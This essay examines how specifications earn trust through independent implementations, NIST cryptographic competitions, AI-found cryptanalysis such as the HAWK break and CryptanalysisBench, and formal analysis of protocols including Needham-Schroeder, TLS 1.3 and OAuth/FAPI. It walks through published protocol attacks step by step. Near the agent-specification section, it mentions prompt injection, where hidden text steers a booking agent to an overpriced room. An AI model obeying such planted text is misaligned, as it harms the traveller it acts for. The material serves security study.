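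Jonas Sicking argued against depending on SQLite because browsers needed new versions for critical bug fixes, but those versions could change how it handled queries and break existing websites. In a later discussion, Arthur Barstow quoted a condition for reviving the work, that two independent, production-quality databases would have to support exactly the same form of SQL with similar performance.

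Some developers thought W3C had made a mistake. Maynard (2011) called the outcome a "catastrophic failure of the W3C process", because a widely used and successful library had become an obstacle. Aryeh Gregor argued that a second implementation matters much less when the first is in the public domain and runs on all major operating systems, although he agreed that relying on one implementation would stifle innovation in the long term. W3C had good reason to stop, because free code prevents one company from controlling the feature but doesn't make the specification clearer.

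Implementations that share a library can still provide independent evidence about a rule if the shared code doesn't implement that rule. For example, two permission systems can use the same code to read dates and still provide independent evidence about the refund rule. If they share the code that calculates the remaining allowance, they provide only one reading of that rule. When many products use a tool protocol's official library, the same question arises about which rules the library implements for them.

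### When AI writes another implementation

Producing several implementations used to be expensive, since writing five programs cost about five times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) links the renewed interest in multiple versions to the lower cost of writing programs with language models. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The developer endel writes in *quic-zig* that Claude Code made it possible for one person to build a full set of QUIC software, which passes most interoperability tests against two established implementations.

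A port like Bun's shows how easy it has become to produce another implementation, but it isn't independent evidence about a specification. The agent doing the port translates existing code, so it normally carries over the original team's interpretation. An agent that works only from the specification could provide better evidence if its errors are not too similar to other implementers'.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent products in which both programs failed at least once. In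 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common error was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Ambiguity in the specification also caused some failures in conditions that compared angles. The excess of shared failures was smaller than in 1986, but this doesn't show that AI agents are more independent than students, because the individual programs had different failure rates.

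Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The 387 figure is somewhat misleading because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting can easily override the errors of one bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 72% for edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost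 no difference.

Many of those models were small or old by late 2026, and the problems had precise specifications with one correct answer, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models interpreting an ambiguous agent specification. Still, both studies suggest that different models provide better evidence than repeated attempts by one model, and that even different models should not be assumed independent without checking.

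For an AI-written program to count as an independent implementation, a standards body could reasonably ask for the following:

- A separate team is responsible for the program and decides how to interpret unclear requirements.
- The agent works from the specification, without access to another implementation's code.
- The implementations do not share a library that performs the function under test.
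- If AI wrote more than one implementation, the teams used models from different developers and disclose which ones.
- The team publishes the questions and assumptions that arose during the work.

Even these conditions leave some doubt, since models from different developers may have learned from the same public code. Libraries can also share a history. *A Binary and System Integrated Analysis Approach for Securing the QUIC Protocol* (2026) tested four QUIC servers from four independent groups, each with a different cryptographic library. These implementations were fairly independent, but two of the libraries, quictls and BoringSSL, began as forks of OpenSSL.

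AI-written implementations are probably most useful while a specification is still a draft. If ten agents produce different refund rules, the authors have a good reason to examine the text, even if the models are similar. They learn much less if all ten agree. Zilles' draft for W3C also treated implementations partly as a sign that a specification met a market need, but a program that an agent can write in an afternoon is weak evidence of demand.

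### Security and effectiveness

Comparing implementations can reveal security problems if the tests include hostile or unusual behaviour. *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations* (Ang, Pope and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 QUIC implementations by sending them valid and invalid messages with varied timing. The tool built a model of how each server responded and compared the models in pairs. It found 55 implementation errors and an ambiguity in the specification that let an attacker easily disrupt a server. These problems remained even though QUIC had already been through years of interoperability testing and become a standard.

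Researchers can also generate tests from a formal model of the protocol, a precise description that a computer can process. *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025) reports running each test 100 times on each implementation. In one test, the success rate ranged from 6% to 97% across seven implementations. These figures show how much ordinary interoperability tests can miss, but they don't measure overall quality, because a single error can cause many runs to fail.

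Both methods work best when an implementation departs from the specification or from the other implementations. They can easily miss a weakness in the design, because all the implementations share it. Successful interoperability is therefore strong evidence that the specification is clear when the teams are independent and the tests are thorough, but only weak evidence that it is secure.

It provides no evidence of effectiveness, because every booking tool may carry out an agent's mistaken cancellation in exactly the same way.

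## How do open cryptographic competitions build trust, and how have they failed?

Cryptographers look for design weaknesses that interoperability tests miss by publishing a new algorithm and inviting everyone to break it before anyone depends on it. The best-known example is the open competition, which NIST, the US measurement agency, has used since the 1990s. NIST turns the winning algorithms into standards that US agencies must use outside national security work, and companies around the world adopt them voluntarily.

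Agent specifications depend on these algorithms. In the Vienna example, the traveller's permission would carry a digital signature, a value that lets the booking tool check that nobody has changed the 600-euro limit to 6,000. If someone breaks the signature algorithm, they could change the limit without being detected, however clear the rest of the specification is.

### From public call to winner

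A competition starts with a public discussion of what the new algorithm has to do. According to IR 7977, NIST's report on its procedures (NIST, 2016), the agency proposes selection criteria, takes comments on them, and then publishes the final criteria with a schedule and submission requirements. Researchers anywhere can enter a design, and the winners give up their intellectual property claims so that everyone can use their designs for free.

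NIST also wants a precise, formal statement of how secure each design should be. A designer might claim, for example, that forging a signature takes at least 2^128 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about ten trillion years to do that many. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work.

Researchers then attack the candidates over several rounds, presenting their results at a conference in each round. NIST announces which candidates advance and publishes a report explaining why, so losing teams and outsiders can compare the decision with the published attacks. As the field shrinks, cryptographers can spend more time on each remaining design. About five usually reach the last round. NIST then selects a winner, explains the choice and proposes a standard, which the public has at least 90 days to comment on.

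Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, collected the losing candidates from four of these competitions.

| Competition | Purpose | Years | Losing candidates | When they left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Encrypting data in blocks | 1997–2000 | 14 | 10 in the first round, 4 in the final |
| SHA-3 | Hash functions, which make short fingerprints of data | 2008–2012 | 50 | 37 in the first round, 9 in the second, 4 in the final |
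| Lightweight | Encryption for small devices | 2019–2023 | 55 | 24 in the first round, 22 in the second, 9 in the final |
| Post-quantum | Encryption and signatures that should withstand quantum computers | 2016–present | 63 | 37 in the first round, 15 in the second, 8 in the third, 3 in the fourth |

The AES competition had 15 candidates, SHA-3 had 51, and the lightweight competition had 56. Each had one winner. The post-quantum process has produced several standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

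The process for DES, the encryption standard that AES replaced, was much more closed. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how NIST asked for proposals in 1973, when it had no cryptographers on its staff. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks other people's codes, evaluated the submissions. IBM, which designed the algorithm, wanted a 64-bit key, but the NSA forced it down to 56 bits, which made searching through all the keys 256 times faster. In 1998, a $250,000 machine broke a DES-encrypted message in 56 hours.

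To choose the AES cipher, NIST asked cryptographers around the world to comment on the criteria and attack the submissions. Only one of the 15 came solely from US authors, and two Belgians designed the winner, Rijndael. NIST approved it in 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher since.

### Why an outsider can prove a failure

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a referee, with an exact condition for winning. For the signature on the traveller's permission, the game would go like this:

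1. The referee creates a secret signing key and a matching public key, and gives the attacker only the public one.
2. The attacker asks the referee to sign any messages it likes, such as permissions for 100, 300 or 600 euros.
3. The attacker submits a new message with a signature. It wins if the signature passes the normal check and the referee never signed that message.

A student who forges a permission for 6,000 euros in this way has proved that the scheme is broken. Nobody has to trust the student's qualifications or follow the reasoning, because anyone can repeat the attack with a new key. The designers can't easily dismiss the attack as unrealistic, because they accepted the rules when they made their claim.

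Other algorithms have different games. Someone attacking a hash function wins by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint, while someone attacking a cipher may have to recover the secret key or tell which of two messages the referee encrypted.

A winning attack proves failure, but the lack of one doesn't prove security. Designers therefore try to show that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. As Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, explain, nobody has proved that these problems really are hard. One example is the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. It starts with g, an element of a suitable mathematical group, and three secret random numbers x, y and z. An attack program A receives g^x, g^y and a third value, which is either g^(xy) or the unrelated g^z. The assumption is that,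 for every efficient program A,

|Pr[A answers 1 when given g^(xy)] − Pr[A answers 1 when given g^z]| is negligible.

The program's answer hardly depends on which value it received. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length as the keys get longer. Cryptographers have studied this assumption carefully for decades, but one new algorithm could refute it.

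People can check an attack by running it only if it takes little enough computation. An attack that takes 2^90 operations would disprove a claim of 2^128 security, but experts would have to confirm it on paper. The game's rules also don't cover every attack. For example, a thief can copy the signing key from a badly protected server without breaking the algorithm, and the traveller loses just as much money as if the algorithm had been broken.

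### Rainbow and SIKE

Most weak candidates fail early. Fluri and colleagues list 47 NIST candidates with known practical breaks, and 46 of them left in the first or second round. The exception is SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys. NIST moved it into the fourth post-quantum round in July 2022, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

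That count doesn't include Rainbow, a signature scheme that reached the third round. In early 2022, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a key for Rainbow's smallest proposed size in a weekend, and NIST dropped the scheme.

The competition kept Rainbow and SIKE from becoming standards, but only just. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, so both had survived more than a decade of public study. The SIKE attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, but the people reviewing SIKE hadn't made the connection. Reviewers with similar training can miss the same flaw, much as separate programming teams can make the same mistake.

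### Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard from outside a competition

The most serious known failure of NIST's cryptographic standards involved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that never went through a competition. Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

The generator relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Here s·P means P added to itself s times. At each step, the generator uses a secret number s to calculate s·Q, which supplies the random output, and s·P, which supplies the next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = d·Q. That person can work out s·Q from one output, trying the possible values for the few bits that the generator drops, and then calculate

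d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P.

This gives the next secret number and therefore all the later outputs.

The number d exists for any such pair of points on this curve, so the risk is that somebody knows it. An outsider can't find out whether anyone does by testing the generator. Someone who knows d wins the security game every time, even though outsiders without it lose. A public game is therefore a poor test of an algorithm whose designer may have a secret advantage.

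The NSA first proposed the generator at ANSI, the American standards institute, then championed it at NIST. Kostyuk and Landau report that researchers warned NIST of a possible bias in the output and a possible backdoor, and they quote a description of the drafts for public review as "not very public". The generator was far slower than the alternatives. NIST raised the concerns with the NSA, which replied that implementers could choose their own points. The NSA also pressed for approval, saying it needed official validation for devices that already ran the algorithm. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the design and found none, but it didn't ask whether someone could have done so.

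NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four random number generators. The following year, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly showed how a backdoor in it could work, but the standard remained in place. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* notes that ISO approved it too. A buyer could have counted approvals from ANSI, NIST and ISO, though none of them established where its elliptic curve points came from.

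In September 2013, the press published documents from Edward Snowden that described NSA efforts to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Five days after the *New York Times* report, NIST reopened the standard for comment, and within the month it strongly recommended against using the generator. The NSA hasn't publicly confirmed that it knew d, but Judson and Feigenbaum think the points were almost certainly chosen maliciously.

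NIST began a review of its whole process that November. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a panel of outside experts examined the process as well, and NIST's advisory committee published its report in July 2014. After two rounds of public comment, NIST issued the new rules in March 2016 as IR 7977. Several of them address what went wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG:

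- A specification for a new algorithm must explain the design and the origin of any constants in it, such as P and Q.
- NIST must publicly acknowledge contributions from the NSA and other agencies that significantly affect a standard.
- NIST must publish the comments it receives on drafts, as far as the law allows, and respond to them.
- NIST must give public reasons for every substantive change to a draft.

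Even with these rules, outsiders must still take a good deal on trust. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA and prevents it from naming some NSA staff. NIST describes a formal process as "necessary but insufficient" and says it needs its own cryptographic expertise to make independent decisions.

Outside researchers spotted the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG, but the review failed because NIST relied on the algorithm's sponsor to answer their objections. A competition would probably have stopped the algorithm early, since faster rivals were available and the sponsor would have had to explain its two elliptic-curve points in public. For any specification, it is worth finding out who can reject a reviewer's objection and whether they benefit from approval.

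### HAWK and the cost of finding a break

In 2022, NIST called for additional post-quantum signature schemes. HAWK, one of the candidates, reached the third round after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would enable an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently until Mythos found one. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea too early, another showed how to use it, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack worked. The human supervisor had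 a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes the general effect as halving the effective key size. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, and HAWK's designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal, which came from being small and fast.

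This attack was easy to confirm because anyone can run the code against HAWK-256 and see that it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result was much harder to check. Mythos made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster against a version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can run it. Mythos took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it.

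### CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues turned the losing competition candidates into a test of how well AI models can break cryptography. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, and the others work at universities. The test has 191 tasks, each built around one algorithm. The model reads the source code and documentation, chooses a possible attack and writes a program that plays the security game. A referee program holds the secrets and responds only to permitted queries. It verifies a win by rerunning the attack with fresh random values.

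The tasks cover 49 schemes with known practical breaks and 142 with no known practical attack, including AES. Because the full versions may be too strong to break, the researchers also made weakened variants, for example with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

The five models in the study, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, each broke 32 to 42 of the 49 schemes with known breaks. Each also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes for which the researchers had found no published practical attack, or 24 to 61 counting weakened variants.

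Models may have read about the known breaks during training, so the researchers examined records of the models' work. In many cases the models had found a different route from the published one. Two models independently discovered how to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, using the same two questions to the referee. Mythos 5 found an attack on KINDI, a post-quantum candidate, that exposed an error in KINDI's published security proof. The researchers believe both findings are new.

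The results for the weakened variants are less reliable. For most schemes, an AI model proposed the variants, which sometimes introduced new bugs that the tested models then exploited. The full-strength breaks are better evidence, although some revealed flaws in the specification more than in the mathematics. The specifications for LIMA and DAGS, for example, omitted security-relevant details, and the models attacked the resulting weaknesses in the code. An unclear specification can therefore be insecure as well as hard to implement consistently.

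Most of the schemes eliminated early had received little attention since, so a model that breaks one of them hasn't necessarily outperformed the experts who studied the winners. But the study's figures probably understate what AI can now do, because the laboratories have since released stronger models.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published AI-assisted results on lattice cryptography, which underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The most prominent result was a new attack that runs on quantum computers. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes the cryptography more efficient but may help an attacker.

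The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. CIRG's members are cryptographers, and several had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

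The attack matters because, when the number of structured components is fixed, its running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for large n. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the slower growth doesn't directly threaten them. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, but doesn't yet know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

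Anthropic found no better attack on the main unstructured lattice systems, and some of its results strengthened their theoretical basis. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence in the systems' favour. It asked AI laboratories to publish more such information, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

### The weaknesses that nobody may describe

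The findings a few days later were much more worrying for systems in use. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography now in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software update can't fix them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are nevertheless moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier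 than planned.

The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Tsai reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Many of today's signed tokens, including those that agent permissions build on, use one or the other.

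The secrecy is easy to justify, because companies need time to replace the old algorithms and a published method could let criminals or foreign governments attack everyone who hasn't finished. But secrecy removes the main advantage of the security game, because outsiders can't run the attack, measure the resources it needs or check whether another algorithm has the same weakness. They have to rely on two companies and the government agencies those companies briefed, including the NSA, whose assurances about Dual_EC_DRBG turned out to be unreliable. This time, however, two competing companies made separate discoveries, and the NSA is urging people to leave the affected systems rather than adopt them.

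Further research may also slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays reports from Axios and Reuters that the US administration asked AI laboratories to stop their AI research into cryptography and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google complied. If the pause lasts, it will reduce scrutiny of the post-quantum algorithms now being adopted.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that adversaries may make the same discoveries, and that cryptography owes much of its strength to open inquiry and independent attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she benefits commercially from confidence in the field. Her argument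 is still persuasive for algorithms that are not yet in wide use, because publishing a break protects future users and harms few current ones.

### What "years without a break" is now worth

Years without a published break are useful evidence only if capable people searched for one and would have published it. A simple calculation shows how much both conditions matter. Let f be the share of candidates with a serious flaw, d the probability that reviewers find an existing flaw, and q the probability that they publish it. If no break has appeared, the probability that the candidate is flawed is

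f(1 − dq) / [f(1 − dq) + (1 − f)].

Suppose that one candidate in five is flawed, so f = 0.2, and reviewers publish everything they find. If they have a 20% chance of finding a flaw, two years without a published break reduce the risk from 20% to 16.7%. If stronger reviewers with AI have an 80% chance, the risk falls to 4.8%. But if the stronger reviewers publish only a quarter of their breaks, the chance that a flaw is both found and published, dq, is again 0.2. The risk is then back at 16.7%, and the lack of published breaks is no better evidence of security than it was with the weaker reviewers.

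The real values are unknown, but HAWK suggests that two years of human review were less thorough than many people assumed. AI also makes a serious search much faster, so the amount and variety of effort matter more than the number of years. A candidate that several different models have attacked for a month, with published budgets and negative results, may have better evidence behind it than one that a few specialists have examined briefly over ten years.

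Nobody can guarantee that an algorithm will survive future attacks, so the ability to replace it matters too. CIRG recommends systems that can switch algorithms quickly and, in some cases, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), published by the news site CyberScoop, similarly treats this flexibility as the measure of readiness, rather than confidence in any one algorithm. A permission specification that allows only one signature algorithm would be hard to fix if that algorithm failed.

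### Is the process working?

Anthropic describes its HAWK and AES results as "cryptography research working as intended", since NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone deploys them. That description is fair for HAWK. Its exact claims and public specification allowed a newcomer to the review to find the flaw. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June, and no product had to change. Rainbow and SIKE also failed before they became standards.

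The HAWK case is less convincing as a defence of the expert review that came before the attack was found. Reviewers missed the attack for two years, and the model that found it didn't exist for most of that time. If NIST had finished a little earlier, it might have standardized HAWK with the flaw still in it.

The December findings are a different kind of failure. If Prince's advice is a good guide, they concern RSA and elliptic curves, which came into use without a NIST competition. If so, the findings do little to discredit competitions, but they are strong evidence against relying on a system's age alone, since both had withstood decades of public study. Three months earlier, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had warned that AI might overturn the unproved assumptions behind public-key encryption.

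### Could agent specifications have a winning condition?

Agent specifications generally have no equivalent of the security game, though some of their requirements could have one. For the Vienna permission, the attacker might control a hotel and read every message on the network, but have no access to the traveller's keys. The attacker would win if the booking tools accepted bookings totalling more than 600 euros. Anyone could run this attack and check the result.

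Before that, the authors would have to decide whether a refund restores the allowance. Otherwise the attacker could get a tool to accept a replacement for the cancelled hotel and claim to have won, and the referee couldn't say whether that was true.

Prompt injection is harder to turn into a game. Hidden text that steers the agent to an overpriced room doesn't break the spending limit, so to count it as a win for the attacker, the authors would have to define what the traveller wanted precisely enough for a program to check. The rules would also have to fix the AI model, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as a break, because the same hidden text might work in three out of 100 attempts on one model and never on its successor. Without such rules, a researcher can show that an agent made a bad booking, but the authors can reply that their specification never promised to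 prevent it.

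## What does expert and formal review find that testing does not?

A protocol can be insecure even if its cryptography is sound and every implementation follows the specification. Interoperability tests rarely reveal such a flaw, so somebody has to examine the design, either by reading it carefully or through formal analysis. Formal analysis means a mathematical proof or a machine-checked search for attacks on a model of the protocol.

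### A flaw in every correct implementation

The classic example is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. It lets two parties on a network, A and B, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a secret key for decrypting it. They also use nonces, random numbers made for a single run of the protocol. If A and B already know each other's public keys, the protocol needs only three messages. "For B" means that only B can decrypt the contents.

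1. A → B: {Na, A} for B. A sends a nonce and its own name.
2. B → A: {Na, Nb} for A. B returns A's nonce with one of its own.
3. A → B: {Nb} for B. A returns B's nonce.

Only B can decrypt the opening message, so A can tell from the returned nonce that B is there. B concludes the same about A when its own nonce, Nb, comes back.

The protocol stood for 17 years before Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that B's conclusion is wrong. In Lowe's attack, the intruder, I, is an ordinary user of the network with its own key, and A begins by contacting I in good faith:

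1. A → I: {Na, A} for I. A starts a normal session with I.
2. I → B: {Na, A} for B. I decrypts the message, encrypts it again for B and pretends to be A.
3. B → I: {Na, Nb} for A. B thinks it is replying to A. I intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. I → A: {Na, Nb} for A. I forwards the reply unchanged, as if it were its own.
5. A → I: {Nb} for I. A sees the nonce it expected and returns the other one, which I can now read.
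6. I → B: {Nb} for B. B is now convinced that it is talking to A.

Lowe points out that if B is a bank, the intruder could include both nonces in a request to transfer £1,000 out of A's account. The intruder hasn't broken any encryption, and every message has the form its recipient expects. Two teams could build this protocol from the text alone and pass every interoperability test, and both products would be vulnerable.

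The fix is for B to add its name to the reply to A, making it {B, Na, Nb}. In the attack, A expects a reply from I, so it would see B's name instead and stop.

The following year, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed how software could find the attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows. Lowe modeled the honest parties and an intruder that could intercept messages, replay them and build new ones from anything it had learned. FDR checked the rule that B may complete a run with A only if A has started a run with B, and found a sequence of eight events after which B could break it. FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol when A and B each took part in one run, and Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

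An earlier published proof of the original protocol was incorrect. Lowe's choice of intruder was crucial because the attack starts with A willingly contacting I, and a model in which every attacker is an outsider would miss it. The Vienna traveller's agent is in A's position whenever it deals with a hotel it has no particular reason to trust.

### TLS before and after deployment

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, shows why the timing of analysis matters. Up to version 1.2, released in 2008, the IETF mostly published each version first and fixed flaws after researchers announced attacks.

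Some of those repairs did not hold. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how an attacker could use a server's error messages to recover the secret used to derive a connection's keys. To stay compatible with older software, the TLS designers kept the vulnerable message format and told servers to hide the errors. Variants of the attack kept appearing, most prominently in 2016. The designers of TLS 1.1 knew that one of its countermeasures left a small timing difference, but they thought nobody could exploit it. Two researchers did in 2013, and the definitive repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL.

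The IETF working group for TLS 1.3 asked researchers to attack the drafts before publication. It also made the design easier to analyse, for example by using separate keys for the opening handshake and the data that follows. In February 2016, researchers and developers met at a workshop to decide whether the protocol was ready.

One of the analyses was by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, who modelled draft 10 with a tool called Tamarin. Tamarin can reason about an unlimited number of simultaneous connections, though the researchers had to guide it with a lot of manual work. Draft 10 met its main security goals. They then added a feature that the working group was planning, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity later in a connection, and found an attack:

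1. Alice connects to Charlie, the attacker, and Charlie connects to Bob's server. Each connection leaves a shared secret for resuming it later.
2. Alice resumes her connection. Charlie resumes his own with Bob and copies the random values from one connection to the other, so the two handshakes match except for their "Finished" messages, which depend on the separate secrets.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires proof of identity. Bob requests a signature, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
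4. Alice signs a fingerprint of her handshake that leaves out the Finished messages. It also fits Charlie's connection with Bob, so Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

As in Lowe's attack, the victim willingly talks to the attacker, who reuses her answers elsewhere. Draft 11 prevented this by including the Finished message in what the client signs. Somebody had already proposed that change, but according to Cremers and colleagues, the working group hadn't known that security depended on it. Before anyone had deployed the flawed version, the analysis showed that the change was necessary. Another team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and didn't find the attack, presumably because the planned feature wasn't yet in the text.

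Early analysis didn't remove every weakness in TLS 1.3. The protocol lets a returning client send data immediately, and an attacker can replay that data. The working group accepted this risk in exchange for speed. After researchers described a specific case, the group added stronger warnings, which only help if application developers read them.

### What analysts found in OAuth and FAPI

Many agent permissions build on OAuth 2.0, which had been a standard for four years when Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) tried to prove it secure in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. Their model included browsers, servers, redirects and scripts as well as OAuth's own messages, and they found four attacks while attempting the proof.

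The most serious was the "mix-up" attack. Suppose a travel site lets people sign in through several account providers, one of which belongs to the attacker. A user chooses an honest provider, but the attacker, who controls the local Wi-Fi, changes the request so that the site records the malicious provider instead. The attacker also changes the site's response so that the user still goes to the honest provider. After the user logs in there, the honest provider returns a one-time code to the site through the browser. Because the site recorded the malicious provider, it sends the code there for confirmation, and the attacker can use it to log in as the user.

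Another attack was possible because the OAuth standard allowed any method of redirecting the browser back to the site, calling the choice an "implementation detail". If the redirect uses status code 307, the browser sends the login form again, and a malicious site can read the user's password. An honest user would notice no difference between the methods, and an ordinary test would not reveal one.

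The other two attacks could log a victim in to the attacker's account. Fett and colleagues confirmed all four attacks on real software, and the working groups agreed that the specifications needed changes. The provider now includes its identity in the reply to prevent the mix-up. With all their fixes in place, the researchers proved OAuth secure within their model.

FAPI is a stricter set of rules for using OAuth in high-stakes settings such as banking. It is meant to stay secure even if some access tokens leak or a developer enters a wrong server address, conditions that would defeat ordinary OAuth. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains FAPI, invited a similar analysis while the specification was still in development. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters, 2019) again found four attacks.

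| Attack | How it works | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo's token | The attacker's own login server gives a stolen token to the app it belongs to, which then uses it for the attacker | The app tells the bank which login server supplied the token |
| Token injection with a replayed identity statement | The attacker exploits a wrong server address to give the app a stolen token, along with a genuine signed statement from the bank's login server | The signed statement includes a fingerprint of the token |
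| Chosen challenge | A malicious app starts a login in an honest app's name, using a secret it chose itself, and later redeems the leaked code | The app signs its login request |
| Leaked login request | The attacker uses a leaked value to make a user work in the attacker's account | No simple fix for most types of app |

FAPI ties each token to one app's cryptographic key, which stops a thief from presenting a stolen token. But in the cuckoo's token attack, the thief gets the rightful app to present it, which contradicts the draft's conclusion that stolen tokens "cannot be used". According to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0*, the working group either mitigated or documented the problems that the researchers reported.

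The foundation and the Australian government paid for an analysis of FAPI 2.0 that accompanied the design from the beginning, and in 2022 the researchers proved its main profile secure. Starting early was useful because adopters didn't wait for the final text. *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols* (Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele) lists Norway's national health login and Australia's consumer data rules among the early users.

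### One ambiguous field and 20 months of repairs

In 2024, the same three researchers found a flaw that affected many specifications. They were analysing OpenID Federation, which helps organisations establish trust in each other's login systems. In the affected systems, an app identifies itself to a login server by signing a short statement. The University of Stuttgart's *Audience Injection* explains that this statement has an "audience" field that specifies who it is for.

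An attacker runs a login server and lists an honest bank's address as one of its own. The app puts that address in the audience field of a signed statement and sends it to the attacker, who presents it to the bank and poses as the app. *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-04* (Tschofenig, 2025), from an IETF meeting, traces the problem to RFC 7523, which hadn't defined the audience values well. The unclear text had made the design insecure, and tests hadn't caught it. One participant pointed out that OpenID's certification tests, which accepted statements with several audiences, would need correcting too.

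*Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (Jones, 2026) describes the response in unusual detail. The researchers reported the flaw privately on 20 September 2024. Within five weeks, the editors of OpenID Federation had changed their draft without saying why, and by December they had fixed FAPI 2.0 and were warning companies in confidence. The public notice followed in February 2025, after implementers had updated their systems. The IETF's correction went through 12 versions as a working-group draft and didn't reach the RFC editors until May 2026. Jones, one of the people responsible for the repair, considers the 20 months this took a failing and the quick agreement on a common fix a success.

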